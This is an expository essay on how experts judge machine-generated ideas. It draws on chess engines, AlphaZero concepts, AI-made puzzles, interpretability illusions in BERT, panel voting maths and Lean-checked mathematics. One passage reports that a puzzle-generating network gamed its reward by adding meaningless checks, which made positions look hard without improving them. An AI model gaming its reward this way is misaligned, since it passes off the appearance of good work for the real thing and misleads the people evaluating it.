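Kasparov's interpretation of the move is less certain. Silver argues that Kasparov took it as a sign of superior intelligence. Andy Boyd, of the University of Houston, repeats this argument but adds that nobody will ever fully know how the move affected Kasparov's play.

The journalist Klint Finley wrote in 2012 that the puzzling move came at the end of the first game or the start of the second, depending on who tells the story. He also quoted the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who admired a refined move that defended "while ahead". Deep Blue was losing at the end of the first game, so Seirawan was probably describing a move from the second, which Deep Blue won. The popular story seems to combine a malfunction with a good move.

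Campbell's account is good evidence that the bug existed, but the evidence about Kasparov's reaction is second-hand. Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* recalls that Kasparov and others also accused IBM of cheating. Deep foresight and secret human help are very different explanations, but either would mean that there was a reason for the move. Kasparov asked for the computer's logs, which could have shown whether there was one, but IBM released them only after it had retired Deep Blue.

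The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* compares experts who interpret game-playing programs to fortune-tellers reading tea leaves. Experiments suggest several reasons experts might find meaning that isn't there, and some reasons to trust them more than the comparison implies.

### Claiming to know what doesn't exist

People sometimes claim to know things that don't exist, which psychologists call overclaiming. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people which financial concepts they knew and included some invented ones. People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed to know more of the invented ones, regardless of how much they actually knew. The effect was specific to each field, so people who felt knowledgeable about biology overclaimed in biology.

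The link between feeling expert and claiming to know fictitious concepts persisted when the researchers warned people that some of the concepts were made up, so a wish to impress probably doesn't explain it. MindBlog's *Overclaiming* (2015) describes a further experiment that changed how expert people felt by giving some an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. The easy quiz made people more likely to say they knew places that don't exist, although it had presumably taught them little geography.

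Although feeling like an expert makes people overclaim more, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* that true experts overclaim less, and that expertise protects people most when they also consider themselves experts. This is encouraging because grandmasters usually have both the knowledge and the confidence.

A grandmaster can notice that an invented opening name is missing from everything they know about openings. But a real alien concept is missing from their knowledge too, so they can't use unfamiliarity to tell real alien concepts from invented ones. They may be as confident as before without the knowledge that usually justifies their confidence.

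This is an inference, because the experiments asked whether people knew a term, not whether they approved of an idea. Later work by the same team also found that overclaiming depends on the information around people, according to OBHDP (2025), a journal's newsletter. The rate of overclaiming in a finance questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of the rate among grandmasters studying AlphaZero.

### Do experts defer to a machine?

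Experts might also approve a bad idea because it comes from a strong machine. Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, tested this with an online chess experiment in which an AI system gave and explained advice. People who knew more about chess trusted the system less. The researchers conclude that explanations are vital for experts and may be overrated for novices. The Island Game experiment showed that even correct explanations can make people worse at a task.

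Other fields show a similar pattern. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis, while novices are more likely to follow wrong advice.

Experts still follow some bad advice. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice reduced accuracy from 51% to 44% on a professional dermatology task and from 51% to 34% among non-experts judging art. The dermatology participants kept a correct first answer against wrong advice about 85% of the time, but dropped a wrong first answer for correct advice only 10% of the time. In the art task, the figures were 67% and 31%.

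The two tasks were too different for a direct comparison of experts and non-experts. But in the art task, people who did better when the advice was bad did worse when it was good. Some of what looks like good judgement may therefore be a general reluctance to change one's mind.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors and lay people on the same teaching decisions. When the AI was wrong and showed only its answer, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and lay people 76%. Some would have been wrong anyway, but both groups made more errors with the AI's suggestions than without them. When the AI gave written reasoning, the groups did not differ significantly. A fluent argument may therefore remove some of the protection that expertise gives.

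People can learn how much to trust a machine if they find out when it is right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied expert quiz players with an AI partner and found that they relied on it too little (3.9%) more often than too much (1.7%). Players' trust improved by about 10% between the first round and the seventh. Stronger players also matched their trust to the AI's accuracy better than weaker players did.

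Feedback is much harder to get for an alien concept. Wolczynski and colleagues had people make a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice, without telling them whether they or the AI had been right. The advice was always appropriate, but people who considered themselves experts accepted less of it as the experiment went on. The decline was smaller when the AI gave no advice on some randomly chosen decisions. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own judgment. If grandmasters react the same way, their acceptance rate could fall during a long session even if the quality of the concepts stays the same.

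None of these experiments reproduces the situation of a grandmaster studying AlphaZero. Experts discount advice partly because they trust their own judgement more, but grandmasters know that the best programs beat them, so they might defer to AlphaZero more than the experts in these studies deferred to AI. Research on chess has not settled this. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) grouped recent chess research into 84 families of studies and found relatively little on human–AI collaboration or on how well players judge their own reasoning.

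### The meaning of neuron 221

Experts usually encounter a machine concept through selected examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's prototypes. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that such examples can make a network appear to encode a simple concept when it encodes something more complicated.

Researchers fed BERT, a language model from Google, 624,712 sentences from four collections of text. They chose a neuron in its final layer and listed the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most. For neuron 221, the lists from three of the collections each suggested a different meaning.

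| Collection | Sentences that activated neuron 221 most |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia passages | Historical events, with the date at the start |
| Novels | Characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie |

Anyone who saw only the Quora questions could reasonably have concluded that neuron 221 detects song titles. The other neurons were similar, averaging 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections.

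Another test examined how easily people find patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets held the sentences that activated a neuron most, some held those that scored highest along a random direction in the network's activity, and some held sentences picked at random. Two annotators looked at each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-scoring or randomly picked.

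| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 80% | 8% |
| A random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% |

Annotators found random directions in BERT as meaningful as individual neurons. They had usually noticed something the sentences did have in common, but that doesn't show that the direction represents it. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along a direction, and its apparent meaning, change with the collection.

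Some directions did have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity increased. Within a single collection of text, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce.

The experiment covered one model and 25 neurons, but the same problem could affect AlphaZero's concepts. A grandmaster who sees four prototypes may find a shared feature that the concept vector does not track in other positions. The teachability filter in the AlphaZero study reduced this risk, but all the prototypes came from AlphaZero's own games, and the illusion in BERT became visible only when the researchers used a different collection of text. A better check would be to find new prototypes for the same vector in human games and in Chess960,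 then see whether the grandmaster's description still fits.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) tried to avoid the illusion by studying neurons that predict one particular next word, using examples from a varied collection of texts. It argues that such neurons should behave more consistently, but concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's activity peaks in only one kind of text. In chess, the probes that Lomasov and colleagues trained on standard positions lost accuracy in Chess960, which fits the idea that some apparent concepts depend on the kind of position researchers use.

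Researchers could make sham concepts by picking a random direction in AlphaZero's network and showing grandmasters the positions that score highest on it. These positions would probably resemble one another, so they would be a much harder test for the grandmasters than positions chosen at random.

### Trying to prove a move wrong

An expert can guard against false endorsement by looking for evidence that the idea fails, but people often don't. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Many guessed "even numbers in ascending order" and tested it with numbers such as 10-12-14. The rule was any ascending numbers, so the test seemed to confirm their guess. Only a test such as 3-5-7 could have shown them that their guess was wrong.

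In *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing*, Cowley and Byrne (2004) investigated whether chess masters look harder for evidence against their own ideas. They compared five masters, including one grandmaster, with five much weaker club players. Each player had three minutes per position to choose a move while thinking aloud. Afterwards, the players said whether each line they had considered would turn out well or badly, and the researchers checked these judgements with the engine Fritz 8.

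Across three positions, masters correctly identified an average of 3.2 lines that would turn out badly for them, compared with 1.2 for the weaker players. Cowley and Byrne conclude that masters are better at refuting their own plans. The published p-value of 0.039 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test gives about 0.08, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

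Masters also judged their lines more accurately overall. Based on the published averages, their verdict agreed with the engine's on about 56% of lines, compared with 28% for the weaker players. They were too optimistic about 29% of lines, compared with 58%. Masters may therefore seem more willing to refute a plan partly because they calculate better. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of lines they wrongly thought were good.

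The players had come up with all these lines themselves. Experts may find it easier to attack a machine's idea than their own, since the person who refutes a scientific theory is often not the one who proposed it, as Cowley and Byrne point out. But a master learns less from failing to refute a move by AlphaZero than from failing to refute one by a club player, because AlphaZero has probably avoided the errors a master could easily spot. Any errors that remain are likely to be harder to find. A master who assumes that AlphaZero has already checked every reply may also stop looking early.

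### Draws that engines missed

Humans have correctly rejected a strong engine's evaluation in some positions, such as fortresses. A fortress is a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break through, however much extra material it has. A human may see that the attacking pieces have no way in and conclude that the game is a draw, while an engine that relies on material and a limited search may evaluate the position as winning for the stronger side.

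The physicist Roger Penrose composed a famous chess position that is completely locked, although Black has a huge material advantage. Datta reports in *CHESS#1244* that engines evaluated the position as winning for Black, yet found all the right moves when they had to defend as White. Their moves were sound but their evaluation was wrong, so an expert would need to judge the two separately.

Zahavy and colleagues measured how accurately engines evaluated 53 fortresses and variations of Penrose's positions. The conventional engines had 20 minutes per move, and AlphaZero had a comparable amount of search.

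| Engine | Positions solved |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 32% |
| AlphaZero | 45% |
| Group of diverse AlphaZero players | 50% |
| Stockfish 15 | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 58% |

The failures seem to come from lack of experience with such positions. A version of AlphaZero with less training and search solved under 4% of them. After it practised by playing itself from the same positions, without seeing the solutions, it solved 96%. But when it practised on one group and was tested on another, it solved only 12%.

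Engine developers have had little reason to fix the problem. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that every change to Stockfish has to pass a series of games the program plays against itself. Fortresses are rare, so detecting them has not added enough strength to justify more complicated code.

The weakness has also appeared in games between engines. *Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) describes an April 2025 game in which Stockfish's evaluation gave it an almost certain win against Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's ideas. Leela gave up its queen to build a fortress and drew after 132 moves. The LessWrong post says Leela does no better than Stockfish on these positions, but it did in this game.

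Engines have since improved. According to the Stockfish team, Stockfish 18, from early 2026, evaluates fortresses significantly better than earlier versions. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 18, though its developers announced no further work on fortresses. Engines still have difficulty with some drawn positions. *The bleeding edge Stockfish seems to have a tactical improvement* (Martan, 2026) describes a composed position in which White can force a draw. Leela found the right first move at once but evaluated the position as a draw only at move 10 of the main line. A development version of Stockfish from March 2026 did so at move 8.

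Fortresses show that experts can disagree with a stronger machine and be right, especially when they can give a reason that others can check, such as the lack of any square where the queen could enter. But players and composers looked for these positions because engines get them wrong, so these examples don't show how often experts are right when they overrule an engine. Humans also see fortresses that don't exist, such as the set-up with a knight against two bishops that Thompson's tablebase refuted.

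### How much is an acceptance worth?

Even a fairly careful expert will approve many bad concepts if most of the concepts they see are bad. The probability that an accepted concept is sound is

P(sound | accepted) = a × s / (a × s + b × (1 − s))

Here s is the share of proposed concepts that are both sound and present in the machine, a is the share of these that experts accept, and b is the share of the other concepts that they accept. The table shows the results for 100 proposed concepts if a is 90% and b is 40%.

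| | Half are sound | A fifth are sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound concepts accepted | 45 | 18 |
| Other concepts accepted | 20 | 32 |
| Chance that an accepted concept is sound | 69% | 36% |
| Chance that a rejected concept is sound | 14% | 4% |

The experts are equally good in both columns, but most of their approvals in the second column are wrong. Their rejections are more reliable because the experts seldom reject a sound concept.

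The 40% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this rate for grandmasters. In the BERT experiment, an individual annotator reported a pattern in about a third of the sets of random sentences and in 91% of the sets from random directions. Seeing a pattern is easier than endorsing a chess concept, and the annotators were not judging whether anything was sound. Still, these figures suggest that 40% is not absurdly high.

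If only a fifth of the concepts are sound, halving the rate of false endorsement from 40% to 20% raises the chance that an accepted concept is sound from 36% to 53%. Leaving the rate at 40% but filtering the concepts beforehand, so that half are sound, raises that chance to 69%. Filters like those in the AlphaZero study can therefore help more than a large improvement in the experts, provided the filters remove unsound concepts and not just ones that are hard to teach.

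For an accepted concept to have a 90% chance of being sound, experts could accept at most 10% of unsound concepts if half of all concepts are sound, and at most 2.5% if a fifth are. Sham concepts could show whether an expert meets this standard, but an expert who rejects all of 20 shams might still have a false endorsement rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. To bring that limit down to 2.5%, the expert would have to reject about 118 shams without a mistake. With four puzzles per concept and ten minutes per puzzle, that would take about 79 hours, while each grandmaster in the AlphaZero study had five hours.

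## What does a panel add to a single expert?

Four grandmasters took part in the AlphaZero study, but each of the 13 concepts went to only one of them, so the study can't show whether a second grandmaster would have agreed with the first. Google DeepMind came closer to a panel in 2025, when it asked three experts to review the same booklet of AI-generated chess puzzles.

### Three experts and one booklet

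To make the booklet, Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*) trained neural networks on four million Lichess puzzles, then rewarded a network for generating positions with a single winning move that a strong engine could find and a weak one could not. They kept the highest-reward positions from about four million generated and used a program to sort them into themes, such as sacrifices. Players rated 2200 to 2300 helped review the top 50 in each theme by hand.

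The booklet went to Amatzia Avni, an International Master for chess compositions, and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler. They picked their favourites and explained why they liked them.

All three experts praised one puzzle. White's rooks are near the black king, but White's queen is out of play on a7. White moves a rook to g6 with check, and Black can capture either rook. After Black takes one, White quietly moves the queen to a1. Black takes the other rook, and the queen moves to f6 with an attack Black can't stop. Avni liked how the queen attacks while still guarding against Black's checks. Levitt stressed the paradox of the sacrifice, and Sadler found the queen's retreat typical of an engine and hard for humans to spot. All three singled out the queen move, so they probably admired the same idea.

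The three experts agreed on little else. Avni highlighted three other puzzles, Levitt two and Sadler three, with no overlap. Veeriah and colleagues conclude that creativity in chess is highly subjective. But a list of favourites is weak evidence of disagreement, because an expert may also like puzzles that narrowly missed the list. Scores from all three experts for every puzzle would have been more informative.

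Sadler said that he prefers natural positions, which could result from reasonable play by both sides, and loses interest when pieces are clearly misplaced. He still praised the puzzle with the stray queen. His preference is sensible for judging puzzles, but it would be risky for judging machine concepts. A position probably looks natural to players when it resembles positions they have studied, so a panel that shared Sadler's preference would tend to reject the ideas furthest from human play.

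The experts also found some puzzles trivial or unrealistic, and thought the collection lacked the depth of traditional endgame studies. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (Feng, Veeriah et al., 2025), the technical paper on the same system, calls the three assessments "exceptionally positive". The review calls the feedback "generally positive", which fits the comments better.

The review is good evidence that the system, with people selecting from its output, can produce some puzzles that experts admire. It can't show how often the system does so, because the experts never saw the millions of discarded positions. It also can't show whether they would have liked human puzzles more, or praised weaker puzzles presented in the same way. The booklet included examples from chess books but labelled them. The researchers could have tested both possibilities by mixing in unlabelled human compositions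 and some of the AI puzzles they had rejected.

Two of the experts, Avni and Levitt, also influenced the system indirectly. The researchers tuned their measure of counter-intuitiveness on a small set of examples, some from books by Avni and Levitt, and took some of the themes from the same books. The system was therefore partly selecting for qualities that these two experts had already described as beautiful, which makes their approval less surprising.

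### Eight raters and forty puzzles

Feng and colleagues also ran a ratings study that did include human compositions. Eight players with Lichess ratings between 2000 and 2400 saw 40 puzzles in random order and scored each from 0 (poor) to 3 (perfect). Ten puzzles came from chess books, ten from Lichess, ten from the booklet, and ten from the AI's output without human selection. Every puzzle had to pass the engine tests for a unique and counter-intuitive solution, and the four groups had the same mix of themes.

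| Source of the puzzles | Realism | Difficulty | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.74 | 2.60 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Booklet | 2.59 | 2.39 | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |
| AI, selected automatically | 2.28 | 2.59 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Lichess | 2.53 | 2.41 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |

According to the paper's summary, experts rated the AI's puzzles as more creative, enjoyable and counter-intuitive than those from books. This is true only of the puzzles in the booklet, and only the difference in enjoyment is large. In a rough calculation from the published standard deviations, treating the eight raters as independent, the difference in enjoyment is about 2.5 standard errors and the difference in creativity is about half of one. The automatically selected puzzles scored below the book puzzles on all three measures, so human selection probably accounts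 for much of the booklet's higher ratings.

This study is more informative than the expert review because it showed that the raters distinguished between puzzles. They gave the ordinary Lichess puzzles clearly lower scores for creativity and fun. But some raters may have influenced the system they were judging, since Feng and colleagues thank the participants in their rating tasks for feedback that helped direct the work.

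People can also catch errors that an automatic filter misses. During training, the network learned to make positions look harder to an engine by, for example, giving the defender meaningless checks. This raised the reward without making the puzzles more creative. A strong player can see that the checks are pointless. Human judges are especially useful here because their mistakes differ from the engine's.

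### When a majority is right

Experts can reasonably disagree about beauty, but a claim that a concept is sound can be true or false. In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out how often a majority of judges will be right about such a claim. His jury theorem assumes that the judges choose between two answers, that each is right with the same probability p, and that their errors are independent. For five judges,

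P(majority is right) = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The three terms are the chances that exactly five, four and three judges are right. If p is 0.7, they are 0.168, 0.360 and 0.309, which add up to 84%. If p is 0.4, the total is only 32%.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% |

Adding judges to a panel that decides by majority vote makes it more accurate if the judges are usually right and less accurate if they are usually wrong.

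An expert who is right only 40% of the time does worse than a coin toss, so they must be relying on something misleading. Chess players do this when they rely on checks and threats in the queen against rook ending. Alien concepts may often mislead experts in the same way, because experts judge them with habits learned from other ideas.

The panel's overall record might not reveal the problem. Suppose a test contains 90 familiar concepts, which each judge gets right 70% of the time, and 10 alien ones, which each judge gets right 40% of the time. A majority of five would be right on about 79% of the whole test, compared with 67% for a single judge. The panel would look clearly better, even though it would be right on about 32% of the alien concepts, compared with 40% for a single judge.

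### When experts share their mistakes

Grandmasters' errors are unlikely to be independent, because they have studied many of the same openings and famous games and now train with the same few engines. According to chunking theory, this shared training gives them shared chunks, so the same familiar idea is likely to occur to all of them first.

Statisticians have a standard formula for how much information correlated judges provide:

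effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between any two judges' errors. The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average score would vary as much as the average of the n correlated scores. When r is 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than two.

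The formula applies to average scores, but correlation also weakens a majority vote. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time. On half the concepts they share a first idea and give the same verdict, and on the other half they judge independently. This gives a correlation of 0.5, and the majority is right about 77% of the time, compared with 84% if they always judged independently.

Unanimous approval is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the earlier example, where experts accepted 40% of unsound concepts and 20% of concepts were sound, one approval gave a 36% chance that a concept was sound. If three experts judge independently and approve, the chance rises to 74%. If they always reach the same verdict on half the concepts and judge the rest independently, it rises to only 47%.

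The smothered mate experiment by Bilalić and colleagues shows how strongly experts' errors can correlate. All 11 candidate masters missed the shorter mate while the familiar one was available. A vote among them would have been unanimous and wrong because they all knew the same pattern.

In the same experiment, 2 of the 11 masters found the shorter mate. If five masters each have that chance of finding it independently, a majority will find it only about 4% of the time. But the chance that at least one of them finds it is 63%, and that player can show the moves to the others, who can easily check them. So a panel should not settle such questions by voting, and a refutation that one member finds and the others can verify should count for more than four approvals.

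Many judgements about machine concepts have no such proof. A player who thinks that AlphaZero's queen sacrifice gives lasting pressure can show some convincing lines, but not every line. A panel then finds it harder to avoid voting, and the correlation between the voters matters more.

### Does skill or difficulty matter more?

Recruiting stronger players is a natural way to improve a panel. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) tested how well a player's strength predicts mistakes, compared with the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position. They used a tablebase to check moves in positions with at most six pieces, and counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The data included 24.6 million moves from an online chess server, where most games were very fast,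 and 880,000 from international tournaments.

The researchers measured difficulty by the share of legal moves that are blunders, which they call the blunder potential, β. A simple model fitted the results surprisingly well:

chance of a blunder = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The number c is how many times more likely a player is to choose any one safe move than any one blunder. It was about 15 for the online players and 100 for the tournament players. Under the model, the tournament players have an 8% chance of blundering when 90% of the legal moves are blunders, while the online players have a 3% chance when 30% are. The much stronger group therefore blunders more often when its positions are dangerous enough.

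Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict whether individual moves in online games would be blunders. They used equal numbers of blunders and safe moves, so guessing would be right half the time. Predictions based on the position's difficulty were 75% accurate, compared with 55% for the two players' ratings and 53% for the time remaining. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve accuracy.

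Skill still matters. Difficulty was a powerful predictor because it varied enormously in the data. When the researchers analysed 25 common positions separately, so that difficulty was constant within each, predictions from the player's rating alone were 62% accurate. Choosing better players is therefore still useful when a panel organiser can't choose easier concepts.

In a few common positions, however, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. They were not taking risks to win, because in the examples the player already had a forced win and a blunder could only turn it into a draw. The study doesn't explain these errors, but they show that higher-rated players can make worse decisions on a particular problem.

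Variation in difficulty also makes judges' errors correlated, even if the judges never confer. Suppose five judges are each right 90% of the time on half the concepts and 50% of the time on the rest. Each is right 70% of the time overall, but their majority is right only 75% of the time, because they all struggle with the same concepts.

An organiser therefore needs to know which concepts are hard for the panel. This study's measure of difficulty depends on a tablebase, so nobody could calculate it for an alien concept. But players can estimate difficulty to some extent. In an online quiz, about 720 participants saw pairs of positions and guessed which one had led to a blunder. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the researchers' model.

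### First ideas and second thoughts

Panel members may judge a concept better if they have time to analyse it. The closest evidence is a 2012 experiment by Moxley and colleagues, in which players had five minutes to find the best move in tactical positions while thinking aloud. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) reports that the players' final moves were significantly better than the first moves they mentioned, especially in difficult positions. Both the stronger players (average rating 2194) and the weaker ones (average rating 1836) benefited from the extra time.

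| Players | Kept their first move in easy positions | Kept it in difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker | 50% | 25% |

The stronger players relied on their first idea when the position was easy and usually abandoned it when the position was hard. A panel that gave only first impressions would lose most of the benefit of reconsidering on difficult concepts, where the panel needs it most.

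Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023), in *Intuition in chess*, point out that the first move a player mentions aloud is not necessarily a snap judgement, because players in this kind of experiment typically study a position for a couple of minutes before proposing anything. The quality of the first move also explained only 7.8% of the differences in skill, compared with 15.2% for the final move. In their own experiment, 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the world's best, saw each position for five seconds and then judged who was better. Skill explained 44% of the differences in accuracy, so first impressions reflect a lot of expertise, at least in positions from ordinary master games.

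The benefit of extra time may depend on the player's strength. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) tested only 34 players, in three groups. The strongest group chose equally good moves without extra time, while the other players chose better moves with it. *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (2026), by Raab, Klenk and colleagues, repeated the study with 92 weaker players, who had 15 seconds for a first choice and later four minutes to calculate. They kept their first choice 37% of the time, and their first choices were not significantly better than their later ideas.

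Top players seem to need time too. Vidulich and Tsang compared the moves of 20 grandmasters in two kinds of tournament game, one allowing about three minutes per move and the other 7.5 seconds. By an engine's estimate, the players lost an average of 0.20 pawns per move in the slower games and 0.38 in the faster ones.

In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) found that professional players' faster moves were better on average, even after accounting for how complex the position was for an engine. Moves made under time pressure tended to be worse, so the result doesn't mean that players should hurry. The researchers think a long decision reflects how difficult the player finds the problem, according to *Complex decisions* (2026), a statement from Sunde's university, LMU. An expert's thinking time could therefore help a panel identify the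 concepts its members are unsure about.

Deliberation by each judge could matter a great deal, because a majority vote magnifies small differences in accuracy. If deliberation raises each judge's accuracy on alien concepts from 40% to 60%, the accuracy of a majority vote among five independent judges rises from 32% to 68%. More time alone may not produce this gain, because the Einstellung effect can keep an expert's attention on the first idea.

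### Members, independence and time

The results support choosing panel members with different experience, even if their ratings are somewhat lower. Grandmasters are weaker outside their own openings, so a panel judging a concept from one opening needs at least one specialist in that opening. A composer of endgame studies might add more than another tournament player, because composers look for ideas that tournament players seldom need.

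Giving every panel member an equal vote can waste a specialist's knowledge. If one member is right 90% of the time and four others 60%, the majority of the five is right only 79% of the time. The organiser would do better to follow the specialist alone, but needs evidence of which member is the specialist for this kind of concept. Testing the members on concepts with known answers can provide that evidence, if those concepts resemble the ones under review.

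Panel members should write down their verdicts and reasons before they see anyone else's, so that their errors are as independent as possible. They should also describe the idea in their own words, so that the organiser can check whether they are all judging the same idea. The people who selected or helped to tune the machine's output should not judge it. Members can then discuss their verdicts and try to refute each other's lines. The organiser should keep the original verdicts to see whether people changed their minds because of an argument or merely because they were outnumbered.

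Each member could give one verdict after a minute and another after a long analysis. If the second verdicts are more accurate on the test concepts, the extra time is worthwhile. If nobody changes their mind on a concept that puzzled them all, the organiser could ask them to assume their explanation is wrong and look for another.

All this takes expert time. If the correlation between judges is 0.5, a second judge adds a third of an independent judge's information, and the next three together add another third. In the hours a five-judge panel would take, an organiser could have two people with different backgrounds judge each concept and use the remaining time for sham concepts.

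## How should experts vet AI outputs outside chess?

A chess panel can check its verdicts against tablebases and engines, but a doctor or an AI safety researcher judging an AI system's idea usually has less to check against. How far the lessons from chess apply to another field depends on how good a chance its experts have had to learn from their mistakes.

### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

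Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, came to this problem from opposite sides. Gary Klein had studied experts who performed impressively, such as commanders of fire crews, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how professional judgement fails. They expected to disagree but settled on the same two conditions for trusting an expert's quick judgement:

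- The environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, which are signs that really do go with particular outcomes.
- The expert has had long practice with those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care seem to have met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found cues that the medical literature had missed, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and built a training course based on the cues. This is a hopeful precedent for learning concepts from machines, because the researchers extracted useful knowledge from nurses who performed well but couldn't at first explain how.

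Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands, so he was infecting the patients himself. An AI warning can make feedback misleading too, though less harmfully. If a hospital treats every patient the system flags, nobody finds out which of them would have fallen ill without treatment.

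Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to the task when they assessed experts' competence. His review found expertise among chess masters, mathematicians, physicists and livestock judges, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Physicians appeared on both lists because they do some tasks well and others badly. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is normal in most professions.

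Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, is too new to appear in Shanteau's lists. Its row in the table is therefore a judgement based on the same conditions.

| Field | Regular patterns | Feedback | Independent check on an AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Strong | Usually within hours | Tablebases for a few pieces, engines for the rest |
| Mathematics | Strong | Slow for long proofs, fast with a proof checker | A proof checker, if the proof exists as code |
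| Medicine | Strong for some diagnoses, weak for others | Often slow, and treatment can hide the answer | Laboratory tests, later outcomes and trials |
| Alignment research | Uncertain, and may change with each new model | Quick for some experiments, slow for rare behaviour | Experiments on the model, but nothing that proves a description right |

An expert with a strong record in a field may still misjudge an alien concept. Kahneman and Klein call chess one of the few activities in which a master will not meet a genuinely new challenge. That seems fair for games between people, but AlphaZero's unusual ideas may be an exception. Experts in every other field in the table do meet new problems.

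An expert's confidence doesn't show whether their intuition is correct. According to Kahneman and Klein, correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same, and confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together. Flimsy but repetitive evidence can therefore make people very sure. Ten similar examples of a machine concept with one fluent explanation are this sort of evidence.

### Mathematics with a proof checker

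On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, all produced by an internal AI model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which every step is small enough for a computer to check. If the check succeeds, mathematicians can know the proof is correct without following it themselves.

Only part of the release was in this form. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete Lean certificates for 42% of it, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) puts the share of results with formal proofs at about a third. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code, and repaired 14 others.

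Proof checking can settle questions that human review leaves open for years. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. He had to fix problems in the first version, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta reports that a formal proof was complete by 10 November 2026. The company Axiom Math also found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising one very long proof. Experts had presumably reviewed those papers, so reviewers missed mistakes even in mathematics, a field that Shanteau lists among those where experts perform well.

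Experts still have to check that the computer proved the right theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses its natural numbers, which include zero. This makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

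Nobody could prove that version, so someone would probably notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3. No number meets that condition, so the statement would make no claim about any number, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

Some statements take much more work to read than others. One of OpenAI's October results rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, in part of the region where they might have existed. Leech and colleagues note that its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard library. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked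 all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because an error in a definition would probably make the theorem false.

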